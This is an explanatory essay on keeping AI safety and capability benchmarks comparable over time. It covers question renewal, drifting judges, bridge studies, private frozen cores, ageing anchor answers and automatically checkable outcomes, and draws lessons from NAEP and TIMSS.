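MLCommons, an industry consortium, described in April 2026 how it plans to renew AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. It has reserve prompts ready to replace any that stop distinguishing between systems, that nearly every system passes or that start to duplicate others. After each change, the organisers will check that the categories, difficulty levels and language remain balanced. People will review the cases that are hardest for the judging models. An outside assessment of 26 benchmarks gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5.

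Renewal of this kind protects a benchmark against memorisation and saturation, but it can remove the fixed point needed to detect changing judges. In simplified form,

average score = quality of the system − difficulty of the questions − strictness of the judges

If organisers replace all the questions at once, a lower score could mean a worse system, harder questions or stricter judges. Matching the difficulty of old and new questions doesn't fully solve this, because organisers estimate difficulty from judged answers. If the judges have become stricter, the new questions will look harder than they are.

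Ho describes the same apparent paradox in NAEP, where changing the test makes it worse at measuring progress, but keeping it the same makes it worse at measuring what pupils are learning now. One solution is a *bridge study*, in which the same test-takers answer old and new questions in the same period. Suppose the same judges give a model 80 on the old questions and 74 on the new ones, so the new questions are 6 points harder. A later model that scores 78 on the new questions would score about 84 on the old scale, if the judges have not changed since. TIMSS links its rounds on a similar principle. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center (2024) analysed the 2023 results together with those from 2019 to put them on one scale.

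*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that such links are easier to make with AI models than with pupils, because every model can answer every question and pupils rarely can. In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead use a reference model as the link. They draw 1,000 fresh questions for each test from a private bank of 220,000 and report each model's score as a percentage of the reference model's. GPT-4o's 82.51 becomes 88.09 because the reference model scored 93.67. Stricter judging would lower both scores, so its effect on the percentage would largely cancel out. This protects the ranking, but the percentage won't show that the judges changed.

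Error also accumulates across repeated links. If a benchmark replaces its questions every month and each link has an independent standard error of 1 point, the comparison between January and the following January has a standard error of √12, or about 3.5 points. A permanent set of items allows a direct comparison between the two.

A reasonable compromise is a *private frozen core*. A benchmark with 1,000 items might keep 200 unchanged and unpublished, and renew the other 800. The core would measure change over time, and the rest would measure how systems handle what people ask now. NAEP is similar. The National Assessment Governing Board describes a long-term trend test that allows direct comparisons back to the early 1970s, and a main test whose trends begin around 1990. The two tests' results don't quite match where they overlap. AI organisers should expect a similar mismatch, and decide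 in advance which part of the benchmark they will use for which question. AIR's *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) favours revising the main test in small, continual steps, which would also make a sudden break less likely.

### How anchors wear out

Judges may recognise an anchor and repeat their earlier verdict from memory, or like the anchor more because it is familiar. The Duke researchers could not rule out the second effect. In each period, a benchmark can include some judges who have never seen the anchors. If they and the returning judges were equally strict at the start, a later difference between the groups would suggest an effect of familiarity, although the returning judges may also have learned from practice. Organisers can also use a large set of anchors and show each judge only a few.

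Leakage into a new model's training data affects saved anchor answers less than it affects test questions, because the saved answers stay the same and people can still judge them. But a judging model that has memorised the human labels could reproduce them while judging new answers differently, which would hide its drift. A system that has seen the requests could also write unusually good answers to them. It is safer to use one private set to monitor the judges and another to test the systems.

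Anchors also become less useful if people accept or reject nearly all of them. If people reject only 2 percent, even a substantial rise in strictness will barely show. The opposite problem is more likely as standards rise, because people may eventually reject nearly all of the anchors. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) deals with a similar problem in testing models. It uses a panel of existing models to place a fixed set of questions on a difficulty scale, but the set gives poor estimates for a model outside the panel's range. It then generates new questions near that model's limits and adds them to the same scale. With human judges, organisers could add answers from current systems every year and have people judge them beside the old anchors before retiring any of the old ones.

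An unchanged answer can also become wrong. If it names a country's prime minister, people should reject it once someone else takes office. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center (2025) checks questions it reuses across rounds for changes in how they perform. AI organisers should do the same, but before they see the new verdicts, they need to set a rule for removing anchors, such as removing those for which the relevant facts have changed. If they discard the anchors whose ratings moved most, they will discard much of the drift they are trying to measure.

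### Outcomes that need no opinion

Some results can be checked without relying on people's opinions. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. It gives the same result for the same proof every year, so a benchmark that tests only whether a system has proved a given theorem doesn't need human judges or anchors. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant. The checker also can't show whether the theorem was worth proving or whether the proof helps anyone understand it.

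Tests of computer programs are less complete. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks. The review found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Because such tests give the same verdict every time, they also repeat their mistakes. Even a good test may check only whether a program works, while users also care whether other people can read and maintain the code.

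Automatic checks can cover only part of what people want from most chatbot answers. A program can compare the dates and figures in a summary with the original document, but whether the summary leaves out too much depends on the reader. A benchmark can score the two parts separately, so that changing tastes affect only the second score. Checkable facts can also help monitor the judges. If people accept more summaries with known false figures than they did a year ago, they have become less careful, even if their other ratings have stayed the same.
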